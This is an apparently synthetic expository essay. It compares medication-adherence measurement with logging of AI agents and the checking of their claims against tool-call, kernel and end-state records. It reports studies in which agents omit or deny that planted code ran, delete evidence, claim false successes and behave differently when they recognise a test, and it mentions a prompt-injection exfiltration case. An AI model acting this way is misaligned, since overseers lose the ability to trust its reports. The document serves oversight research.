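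Of 7,391 recorded uses, 599 (8%) contained at least one technique error. When the researchers counted these uses as missed doses, adherence in the first month was 10% lower. For some patients the difference was much larger. One took roughly the prescribed two doses a day in the first week, but only 0.8 a day were free of serious errors. Another patient's error rate rose from 8% to 55% after training, a change that a dose counter would not have shown. Staff had reminded this patient to breathe out fully before inhaling, and the patient began breathing out into the inhaler.

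In an exploratory analysis, improvements in patients' quality of life were related to adherence when the measure included technique, but not when it covered only the time of use. This suggests that the microphone recorded something that mattered to health, though the analysis covered only about 50 patients. The first version of the device failed in 13% of cases and the second in 6%. Someone also had to interpret the sounds, and two people who classified the recordings by hand agreed well but not perfectly (a kappa of 0.7). Even a perfect recording can't show how much of the drug settled in the lungs.

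For tablets, the nearest equivalent is a "digital pill". *Technological Interventions for Medication Adherence in Adult Mental Health* describes these pills as sending a signal to a sensor on the patient's body once activated in the stomach. The paper found five studies of them, all with antipsychotic drugs. The signal shows that the pill reached the stomach, a step between opening the bottle and absorbing the drug that clinicians must infer when they use caps or pill counts.

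### How far back a sample reaches

An assay measures the drug itself, but a single sample covers only a limited time. The limit depends on the drug's half-life, the time in which its level falls by half. If the level starts at C₀ and the half-life is h, the level after time t is

C(t) = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

Tenofovir has a half-life of nine hours in plasma, the liquid part of blood, so about 2.5% of the starting level remains two days after a dose and about 0.4% after three days. How far back a test can detect a dose therefore also depends on the lowest drug level it can measure. In FEM-PrEP, Agot and colleagues treated 10 nanograms per millilitre as the sign of a pill in the past day or two, and 0.25 nanograms per millilitre as the sign of at least one pill in the past week.

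Blood cells convert tenofovir into tenofovir diphosphate, which has a half-life of more than 72 hours. At least a fifth of it remains after a week, so each dose adds to what is left of the earlier ones. *Comparing pharmacologic measures of tenofovir exposure* (Baxi, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2018) reports that one type of white blood cell covers the previous 7 to 14 days. Dried blood spots, which are drops of blood dried on a card, contain red blood cells and cover about 30 days. Hair takes up the drug as it grows, so the centimetre nearest the scalp reflects roughly the past month.

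A hair sample covers a longer period than a plasma sample, but it gives only one average for the month and can't show which days the person missed. A plasma sample reflects only recent doses, so it can make a person who takes pills only before clinic visits look fully adherent.

Samples that detect a drug over different periods can together show a dosing pattern that neither would show alone. *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial* describes a score that combines drug levels in plasma and in cells. Detectable drug in plasma with very little in the cells meant that a participant had taken a few doses over the four weeks. Plenty in the cells but little in plasma meant that she had taken several doses early on, then stopped in the last week or two.

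Adherence measures can be hard to reconcile. Baxi and colleagues tested 47 men in San Francisco who were assigned to tenofovir, and one had the drug in his hair but none in his plasma or blood cells. They concluded that he had probably taken it earlier and then stopped. He had reported taking 70% of his pills, but his pill-bottle cap had recorded no openings in the previous 90 days. The hair they tested should have reflected only about one month, so either it covered a longer period than expected or the hair or cap record was wrong.

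An assay also can't show where the drug came from. Baxi and colleagues found tenofovir in the hair, plasma and blood cells of one man assigned to placebo, and suggested that he was taking the drug without telling the researchers. He had probably swallowed tenofovir, but the tests couldn't show whether he was taking the study's pills.

### From a drug level to a number of doses

Laboratories measure the concentration of a drug in a sample, but researchers want to know how many doses the person took. To relate the two, researchers watch people swallow a known number of doses and then measure the drug concentration. *Strong Relationship between Oral Dose and Tenofovir Hair Levels* describes such a study using hair samples. Twenty-four adults took tenofovir two, four and seven times a week, for six weeks at each frequency, with breaks in between. The median level in their hair rose with the number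 of weekly doses.

In *Adherence thresholds for emtricitabine-tenofovir disoproxil fumarate preexposure prophylaxis against HIV acquisition*, Mugwanya, Saina and colleagues (2025) did the same for dried blood spots with 54 young women in Kenya. They randomly assigned each woman to two, four or seven pills a week for eight weeks. Staff watched the women take 1,790 of the 1,792 expected doses, mostly in person and otherwise by live video, in which the woman opened her mouth to show she had swallowed the pill. Because tenofovir diphosphate had a half-life of 17.5 days in the spots, its levels were still rising slightly after eight weeks, so the researchers used a model to estimate where the levels would settle.

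| Pills per week | Median settled level (femtomoles per punch) | Range measured at week 8 | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 416 | 241–605 | 350 |
| 4 | 832 | 291–1,578 | 700 |
| 7 | 1,457 | 496–2,979 | 1,250 |

A punch is a disc three millimetres wide cut from the card. The medians rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of pills, so the test works well for comparing groups. It works less well for individuals because the ranges overlap so much that a level of 500 fell within the ranges of all three groups.

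An earlier American study set each cut-off near the level that three quarters of people on that dose exceeded, so about a quarter of people who take four pills a week will fall below the cut-off for four. *Adherence thresholds of tenofovir diphosphate in dried blood spots* reports that researchers most commonly use 700 to define adequate adherence for HIV prevention, but that levels often differ between populations with the same adherence.

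Calibration also assumes a steady pattern of use. If a woman takes a pill every day until her level settles at 1,457 and then stops, 17.5 days later the level will have halved to about 730, which is still above the cut-off for four pills a week. Mugwanya and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the cut-offs to give feedback to individuals.

Readings also depend on how the laboratory extracts the drug from the card. A newer method yields 1.27 times as much drug as the old one, so Mugwanya and colleagues raised the cut-offs to match. A reading of 800 indicates four to six pills a week with the old method and two or three with the new one.

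The Kenyan study also helps explain an earlier conflict between cap records and blood tests. In large studies of African women whose caps indicated at least four doses a week, only 62% had blood levels above the American cut-off. Mugwanya and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how the women's bodies handled the drug that could explain this. If all the women had taken at least four doses a week, about 75% or more should have been above the cut-off, so some of the recorded openings were probably not doses.

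### The instruments side by side

In the table below, "alter" includes both editing the stored data and changing what the instrument detects. Several instruments depend on the patient whose report they are meant to check.

| Instrument | Step observed | Time resolution | Direction of error | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill data | Medicine dispensed | Weeks or months between refills | Usually overstates use; understates it if the patient has another supply | Pharmacy or insurer staff; the patient, by collecting medicine and not taking it |
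| Pill count | Tablets gone from the container | One total per visit | Usually overstates use; understates it if the patient was finishing an old supply | The patient, by removing tablets; staff who count them |
| Electronic cap | Container opened | Time of each opening | Overstates use after openings without a dose; understates it when patients take out several doses or leave the bottle at home | Anyone who opens the bottle; researchers who correct the data |
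| Acoustic inhaler monitor | Dose released and inhaled | Time of each use | Understates use if the device fails; can't show how much drug reached the lungs | The patient, but a false entry needs the sound of an inhalation; researchers who classify the sounds |
| Digital pill | Tablet in the stomach | Time of each dose | Understates use if the patient doesn't wear the sensor | The patient, by removing the sensor |
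| Plasma level | Drug absorbed | Mostly the past two or three days | Overstates use if the patient took pills just before the visit; misses earlier doses | The patient, by timing doses; laboratory staff |
| Level in blood cells or dried blood spots | Drug absorbed | One average over one to two weeks (white cells) or about a month (spots) | Either way, because people on the same dose have different levels | The patient, only by changing how many doses they take; laboratory staff |
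| Level in hair | Drug absorbed | One average, about a month per centimetre | Either way, for the same reason | The patient, only by changing how many doses they take; laboratory staff |

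## What can be recorded about an agent's actions

An agent's action, like a dose of medicine, passes through several steps before it achieves anything, and each kind of record covers only some of them. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent has to issue a command that adds the request to the booking, and the scaffold has to run it. If the command works, the booking record changes, but the hotel still has to provide the quiet room.

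In Microsoft's example, the agent looks up the reservation and tells the traveller that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. The conversation looks successful, and the traveller discovers the problem at check-in.

An agent's closing report and any comments it makes along the way prove only what it told the user. Four other sources can confirm or contradict these statements, each at a different step.

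| Channel | Who writes it | What it can prove | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's narration | The model | What the agent told the user | Whether any step took place |
| Tool-call log | The scaffold | Which commands the agent issued, with what details, and what came back | What a script did once it was running; whether the model used what came back |
| Operating-system and file logs | The operating system, or a monitor outside the agent's control | Which programs ran and which files they read, changed or deleted, in order | What the user asked for; what happened on other organisations' computers |
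| End state | Whichever program last changed the file or database | How things stand after the run | How they came to be that way; changes that something later undid |
| Outside party's record | A bank, mail server or hotel | What reached the other side | What the agent did beforehand; often, which user made the request |

### Commands and what they set off

The tool-call log is the most direct evidence of what an agent tried to do. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether agents reveal confidential information during routine office work. In one task, the agent had to email a meeting summary to people at two companies. The agent's source notes included a private reminder that one company might sue the other. A model judge checked for the reminder in the text the agent passed to the email tool, rather than in the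 agent's description of the email. An agent could truthfully report sending the summary but not mention that it included the reminder.

Baek and colleagues marked the safety check "not applicable" if the agent never sent the email. Otherwise, an agent that failed at the task would have looked discreet. In one set of runs with one model, this rule excluded 67 of 350 safety checks (19%).

A tool-call log is weaker evidence of what happened after a command than of the command itself. Coding agents often run shell commands, and a script started that way can change files that no tool call names. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape logging built into the agent's own software. The operating system handles everything the script does, but its records lack the context needed to distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script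 from a hijacked agent writing a harmful one.

Zheng and colleagues' tool records both an agent's actions and the messages between the agent and its model. To record actions, it places small monitoring programs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to call to open a file or start another program. It matches messages to actions by timing, by which program started which, and by shared details such as file names. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server, and the tool condensed the 521 recorded events into 37. Monitoring slowed three coding jobs by an average of 2.9%.

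In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what monitoring tools record when work passes from an agent to an unrelated program. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate program on the same computer later read the renamed file. Langfuse, a logging tool for AI applications, recorded the agent's part but not the other program's, because no one had set up that program to report to it. The kernel monitor reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs and slowed the computers by 0.2% to 3.5%.

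Cui and colleagues designed this chain themselves, so the result doesn't show how much the monitor would catch in ordinary use. The monitor misses some ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping a file directly into memory. It can also link too much, because it associates a program with everything its helper programs did, even if the program never used their results. It doesn't record prompts, so it can't show what the user wanted.

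Some effects occur after the session log has ended. An agent can schedule a command to run an hour later, and the operating system's scheduler will start it. Zheng and colleagues' tool would not connect that command to the agent, because it follows only programs the agent started and looks for effects within half a second of a model's reply. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, attach a label to every file the agent writes. The label identifies the exchange with the model that led to the file being written, and any program that later opens the file inherits the label. Labelling increased running times by up to 8%. Bao and colleagues demonstrated the method on two cases but have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated programs or fail to reach related ones.

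Like the tool-call log, a kernel log can't prove that the agent used what it read. The best evidence of use is indirect, such as an answer containing a detail that the agent could only have gotten from the file. The planted defects in OverclaimBench are details of this kind.

### Histories and end states

Yang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, compared agents' reports with both a history of events and the end state. They gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder that also held a planted file. The agent's ordinary work could cause the computer to load this file instead of a trusted one and run its hidden code, which was harmless and only wrote a marker file. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every time a file appeared, changed, moved or disappeared. The researchers counted the code as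 having run only if both this log and the agent's command history showed that it had.

The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those the agent did not mention the problem in its final report. In the other 13 the agent did mention it, but in three of these it denied that the code had run, although the file logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent had written something that showed awareness of the risk, so at least 33 of the 49 reports that did not mention the problem left out a concern the agent had already expressed.

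The final state of the folder could also mislead. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker file, so someone who inspected only the folder could have concluded that the code never ran. In another trial, the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been, which made it look as if the code had run when it had not.

Yang and colleagues used a single scaffold and ran only six trials per model, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But even one deleted marker shows that an end state can't prove something never happened. The folder shows whether the marker exists now, but only the history shows whether the code ever ran. A user who wants a bug fixed mostly needs the end state, but one who wants to know whether an agent exposed a password needs the history, because deleting the evidence doesn't undo the exposure.

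A history can also look right when the end state is wrong. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's testing software, comes with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task. After every run, a program compared the records the agent left with those the task called for.

The program usually ignores the order of the tool calls, because an agent that checks the support ticket before the booking, or retries a failed lookup, can still complete the task. A model judge checks only what a database can't record, such as whether the agent in the quiet-room task warned the traveller that the hotel might not be able to meet the request.

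Microsoft then examined the logs of the failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| What went wrong | Average share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error or failed lookup, with no effective recovery | 77.5% |
| A call succeeded but made the wrong change | 12.1% |
| The agent gave an incomplete, contradictory or premature answer | 7.9% |
| The agent looked things up but never attempted the change | 2.5% |

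Most of these failures leave an obvious sign in the log, such as an error message. The 12.1% are harder to spot, because a log that lists only the calls and whether they succeeded would look normal. To find the fault, someone has to know which booking the agent should have changed and to what. These figures count failures regardless of what the agent said, so they are not rates of false success.

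A correct end state is evidence about one run only. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models, succeeded in 65% of its attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 128 of the 507 tasks (25%) and never succeeded on 45. Checking one run therefore doesn't establish that the agent can be trusted with the same task again, just as one blood sample doesn't establish how a patient will take a medicine next month.

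### Comparing a database before and after

A check of the end state can overlook damage if it covers only the record that was supposed to change. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, avoid this by comparing complete copies of a database from before and after the run. They built replicas of four office services (Box, Slack, Linear and Google Calendar) and wrote 224 tasks for them. Each row in a database table has a unique identifier, so a program can sort the differences into three groups:

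- Added rows have an identifier that appears only in the later copy.
- Deleted rows have an identifier that appears only in the earlier copy.
- Changed rows have the same identifier in both copies but different contents.

In one Agent-Diff task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis and delete the misfiled one. It must then read the other copy and tag it "Latin_America" if the text mentions Argentina. Agent-Diff should find one deleted file and one new tag. If the agent also renamed an unrelated folder, a check that looked only for the two expected changes would still pass the run. Agent-Diff would fail it, because every difference must either match an expected change or involve a field that the task marks as ignored, such as the time of the last update.

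In the same task, the comparison would not detect an agent that guessed the file's contents and added the tag without reading it, or one that deleted the wrong file and then restored it exactly, because the database would end up the same. Someone would have to look at the log to rule out either.

The replicas also omit some effects of the real services, such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues leave out because the agent never sees them. If an agent in a real office posted a message by mistake and then deleted it, the database might end up correct even though colleagues had already read the message in a notification.

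### Records kept by outside parties

The final step often happens where neither the user nor the scaffold keeps records. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent said it had refunded $686 to a customer's card, but the airline's database had no record of a refund. An entry would have shown only that the airline had registered the refund, and the customer's bank would still have had to confirm that the money had arrived.

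When an agent tries to send an email, the tool call shows the text and the mail server's log shows whether the server accepted the message, but neither shows whether anyone read it.

An agent usually can't edit a bank's or a mail server's records, so they are good evidence against a false report. But they cover only what reached the bank or server, and they may not identify the person behind a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the user's identity can be lost when one agent delegates to another. The main agent summarises the user's task and passes part of it to a subagent, which contacts an outside service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service can then prove that a request came from a company's system, but not who asked for it or what they originally wanted.

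### Subagents and hearsay

Delegation creates a similar gap in the main agent's log. If a subagent replies that it has read all 12 files, the main agent's log contains that statement but may not contain a record of the subagent reading them. Without the subagent's own log, the statement is hearsay, which the main agent then repeats in its report to the user.

Some models often delegate work to subagents. In OverclaimBench, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs, and the two GLM models each did so in 74 of 100. The command-line programs store subagents' activity in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to merge the separate session records into the main log before scoring. Without this step, files that only a subagent had opened would have counted as unread, and some truthful claims of a complete review would have looked like overclaims. Missing subagent records can also leave false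 claims unchecked.

The scaffold's design determines how much work it takes to record delegation to subagents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five agents that can start subagents, each through a different mechanism. In one of them, OpenHands, delegation passes through the same event stream as every other action, so the history includes it automatically.

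Monitoring the operating system is another way to record subagents' actions. Zheng and colleagues monitored six Claude Code subagents working on the same software project and recorded 3,153 events. The events showed that some agents had repeatedly waited and retried because another agent had locked the files they needed. Logging within each agent's own software would not have shown this.

### Linking claims to evidence

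Someone with a complete log still has to find the few entries that bear on a claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links each claim in an agent's report to the evidence. The tool first copies the session's log unchanged and indexes it by fixed rules. A language model then groups the entries into steps and phases and connects them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links to the files, commands and tests behind it.

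In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing points in the network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its closing message, the agent reported one passing run. A map of which test covered which behaviour let a reviewer see how much the claim of success included.

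A model infers the links, so they may be wrong. Kim and colleagues call the map an aid to checking, not a source of truth, and keep the original entries available beside it. The triggers that record events during a session may also miss some tools, so they rely on the copied transcript for a complete account. They demonstrate the tool on two sessions, which doesn't establish whether reviewers would catch more false claims with it.

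*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) applies the same idea to written work. A reviewer reads each claim alongside a packet of evidence, records how the two relate, and sends the result to the author for review.

### The case for reading logs

Most tests of agents publish only the share of tasks that each agent passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can overstate or understate how well agents perform. Their main example is tau-Bench Airline, part of the predecessor to the customer-service test that Advani analysed. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, had model judges read the logs, and checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions,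 and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 agents by the share of tasks they could complete five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had consistently passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from checking them by hand. The higher average doesn't prove it, because removing the hardest half of any test would also raise the scores.

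Faulty tasks can distort judgments of an agent's reports as well as its ability. An agent that did the right thing in a faulty task and truthfully said so would appear to have reported a false success. Advani's counts also depend on the expected end states being correct.

The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed it to, even though the two had roughly equal scores.

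Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs would still be necessary with better tests, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. They cite agents that found a test's answers online. They also argue that results aren't all that matters, because a test is meant to predict future behaviour, and a result reached by a shortcut may not do so. Checking whether an agent's claims about its actions are true requires a log in any case.

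A more practical objection is that model judges have to read most of the logs, and they make mistakes too. In Advani's tests, five models read complete transcripts and decided whether the agent had finished its task. Even with the task's full specification, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5. They tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple program that weighed words and phrases scored 0.83.

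Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 for judges who saw only the sequence of calls in AppWorld, but that figure is a poor measure of their ability. It compares false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both, so a perfect judge would have given the same answer every time and scored 0.5.

The judges in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older models, and they had to answer a broad question. Kirgis and colleagues recommend asking about one specific behaviour, writing down what counts as an instance of it, and comparing the judge's answers with people's on a fresh sample. The practical guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise begins with defining the purpose of the analysis. It is easier to tell from a log whether an agent issued a refund and whether the call returned an error than whether the agent succeeded.

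### Cost, privacy and missing logs

Logs cost much less to store than to read. For *AgentLogs* (2026), Richards, Horikawa and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions in which coding agents worked on public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The 75.6 million log entries take up 63 gigabytes, or about 100 kilobytes per session. Kirgis and colleagues concede that having the best models read very long logs several times can be too expensive, but they argue that reading a few logs closely still reveals more than spending the same money on extra test runs.

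A full log also copies whatever the agent read. In one of Baek and colleagues' tasks, the files for training new employees contained personal passwords and health information. If an agent opened those files, its log would contain that information even if the agent never revealed it.

Removing sensitive material can make a log useless for checking an agent's reports. According to Richards and colleagues, an earlier dataset, TraceLab, protected its 43 developers by deleting prompts, tool inputs and agents' output, so no one can compare what those agents claimed with what they did. *AgentLogs* keeps all three because GitHub already displays them publicly, but it omits names and email addresses from users' profiles. For private logs, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

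Even a large public collection has gaps. The average number of tool calls that Richards and colleagues report implies that just under 2% of their sessions have no log entries. The model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions. Many session records also lack the instruction file or comment thread that shaped the request. This context may appear in the log but can be hard to extract. Without it, a reviewer who knows everything the agent did may still be unable to judge the claim "I did what you asked".

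Gaps in the records can also bias a sample. *SWE-chat*, the source of many of the sessions that Transluce examined, includes only developers who installed a logging tool and saved its records alongside their code. Richards and colleagues argue that this favours sessions that went well, since developers are less likely to save work they abandoned. An agent can falsely claim success only in a session that failed, so the rate of false claims in such a sample may be too low.

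## How being observed changes behaviour and the record

People who know they are being monitored may act differently, so even an accurate record can mislead. A patient with an electronic cap on a pill bottle may take more tablets while the monitoring lasts, or only in the days before a clinic visit. In both cases the cap correctly records what the patient did, but adherence is lower at other times. A patient may also keep skipping tablets and throw away the leftovers before staff count them, which makes the record itself wrong.

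### Randomised tests of monitoring

The direct way to test whether a monitor raises adherence is to give one to a randomly chosen half of a group, then compare the halves using a measure that doesn't depend on the monitor. *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?* (Sutton, Kinmonth and colleagues, 2014) reports such a trial with 226 people with type 2 diabetes at 13 British clinics. Half received their main diabetes tablets in a bottle with an electronic cap, and half in ordinary packaging. Nurses told the first group that the cap counted openings. After eight weeks, the researchers compared the two groups' scores on an adherence questionnaire, which ran from 5 to 25, and their results on a blood test that reflects recent sugar levels.

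The monitored group scored 0.4 points higher on the questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.8. Its blood sugar was also slightly better, but chance could easily explain either difference. These results are consistent with monitoring having no effect or raising adherence slightly.

These results are weaker evidence against a large rise in adherence than the narrow interval suggests. Among the monitored patients, questionnaire scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the cap data, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Patients also began with an average score of nearly 24 out of 25, which left little room for improvement, and eight weeks may be too short for a change in adherence to show in the blood test. Of the 797 potentially suitable patients the clinics identified, those who agreed to take part may have been unusually careful with their tablets.

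Sutton and colleagues found two earlier randomised trials, with conflicting results. Among 93 psychiatric outpatients taking lithium, those with electronic blister packs collected 82% of their refills, compared with 69% for those with ordinary packs, but three other measures of adherence showed no significant difference. Among 120 people taking HIV drugs, the monitored group reported taking 91% of their pills as prescribed after four weeks, compared with 94% in the control group. Sutton and colleagues concluded that monitoring may raise adherence a little and that the advantages of electronic caps outweigh this effect.

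According to Denhaerynck and colleagues, most patients who say a monitor changed their habits say they took more of their medicine. A monitor can also be inconvenient, since a patient can't easily use a pill organiser and a monitored bottle for the same tablets. In *Psychometric Properties of Measuring Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence* (2024), 19 of 54 men with HIV said an electronic pill dispenser had changed their adherence. The odds of adherence, as the dispenser recorded it, fell by about 3% with each day of use. The dispenser may have improved adherence at first and then lost its effect, or the men may have gradually stopped using it. The decline was no different among the men who said the dispenser had changed their adherence.

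### Adherence around clinic visits

A clinic appointment can affect adherence more visibly than a monitor does. Cramer and colleagues (1990) found that adherence averaged 88% before a clinic visit, 86% after it and 67% a month later. Lam and Fresco, who quote these figures but credit them to another team, call the pattern "white coat adherence".

Adherence was almost as high after the visit as before it, so a wish to impress the doctor can't fully explain the rise around the visit. Patients with only that motive would have had no reason to keep taking their tablets afterwards. The visit may also have reminded patients or renewed their motivation.

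Whatever the cause, a test that covers only a short period will overstate usual adherence if it is done on the day of a visit. A plasma sample mostly reflects the past two or three days, so it would capture the period of 88% adherence and miss the period of 67% adherence. Lam and Fresco suggest that staff should ideally not tell patients the date of a visit in advance, but acknowledge that this conflicts with patients' right to control their own treatment.

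### The emptied inhalers

The clearest evidence of patients altering a record comes from the Lung Health Study, a five-year trial in smokers with early lung disease. It tested an inhaler and help with quitting smoking. Participants were supposed to take two puffs from the inhaler three times a day. Some inhalers had a Nebulizer Chronolog, a device that stored the date and time of every puff.

*Unpredictability of deception in compliance with physician-prescribed bronchodilator inhaler use* (Simmons et al., 2000) examined the first year's data from 101 participants who did not know what the device did. Thirty of them released more than 100 puffs within three hours at least once. Most of these episodes came shortly before a clinic visit, which suggests these participants were emptying their inhalers to hide missed doses.

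Suppose a participant who is prescribed six puffs a day uses the inhaler correctly on 13 days of a 30-day month, then releases 102 puffs, or 17 days' medicine, on the evening before the visit. The total is 78 + 102 = 180 puffs, exactly the prescribed amount, so weighing the canister would indicate perfect adherence. Time stamps would show correct use on only 13 days (43%), and would also show the participant emptying the inhaler.

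Neither canister weights nor self-reports revealed which participants had emptied their inhalers. Both measures were similar for the 30 who had and the 71 who had not, although the time stamps showed lower adherence among the 30. A clinic that checked the reports against the weights would have found that they agreed. Simmons and colleagues also could not identify the 30 from their age, smoking, symptoms, lung function or other information the trial had collected.

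Among another 135 participants who knew what the device recorded, only one emptied an inhaler in this way. The two groups may have differed in other respects, but the difference between 30% and less than 1% is large. The informed participants knew that the device stored the time of every puff, so they would have realised that emptying the inhaler would expose them.

People who knew about the monitor still missed doses. In *Improving inhaler adherence in a clinical trial* (Nides and colleagues, 1993), some participants received detailed feedback from the device. After four months they used their inhalers an average of 1.95 times a day, or 65% of the prescribed three, compared with 1.65 times, or 55%, in a control group that received no feedback. They also took the correct two puffs on 80% of those occasions, compared with 60.3% in the control group. The comparison can't show how much of the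 improvement came from being watched and how much from learning about one's own mistakes.

*The Effect of Connected "Smart" Inhalers on Medication Adherence*, a review, reports similar bursts of use in a later trial. On 53 occasions, one of the 110 participants took at least ten puffs of a preventive drug in a single day. A quarter of these occasions fell on the day of a clinic visit, far more than expected by chance, since few days are clinic days. Some of the others may have been honest use, because patients sometimes take extra doses when they feel unwell.

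### Models that recognise tests

A scaffold can log an agent's actions both in tests and in ordinary use, so the closest equivalent to a patient learning about a monitor is a model inferring that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model then acts differently, rates measured in tests may not hold in ordinary use.

Recent models recognise most tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's work from real ChatGPT conversations and standard tests, and asked separate copies of the model to tell them apart. The copies classified only 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the test sessions, depending on the group of tests. The copies seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save code in a file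 called solution.py.

That separation between tests and real conversations may be unusually clear because several of the tests involved coding, while the real conversations excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) included real coding sessions as well as chats among its 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real use; guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

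Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The scores don't show whether a model thinks about being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues looked for this in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs in tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such statements were extremely rare in its tests, but says that models are probably sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down.

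How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to whether testing affects it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test questions from real users' messages. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a 7% difference in style remained. In a smaller experiment with another model, the remaining difference was 65%.

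### From recognition to behaviour

Recognising a test does not always lead to better behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told instead that the situation was real. Better behaviour under test would not explain the second drop. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Across models, the ability to recognise tests was only weakly related to most of the other effects the researchers measured.

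These were mostly small models, but more direct evidence comes from a larger one. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had improved its results, although suppressing these patterns could have affected the model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because its frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

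Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a simulation if it concludes that nothing there has real consequences. None of these experiments compared agents' closing reports with logs, so they can't show whether the rates from tests such as OverclaimBench overstate or understate overclaiming in ordinary use.

### Tests and ordinary traffic

Studying real sessions avoids the problem of agents recognising tests, which is one reason Transluce gives for doing so. But we can't tell from its results how much that recognition distorts tests. The overselling rate it found in public sessions is close to the rate of explicit overclaims in OverclaimBench, but the tasks and definitions differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

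In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measured the same behaviours in the same way before and after a model's release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The researchers used the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in the simulation to forecast its rate after release, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

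The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a kind of false report in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation's software and the real service. A test can therefore give the wrong rate even if models can't recognise that they are being tested.

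Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues used another model as a simulator to generate the tools' responses in coding sessions. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions judged the simulated one to be real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

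### Altered records

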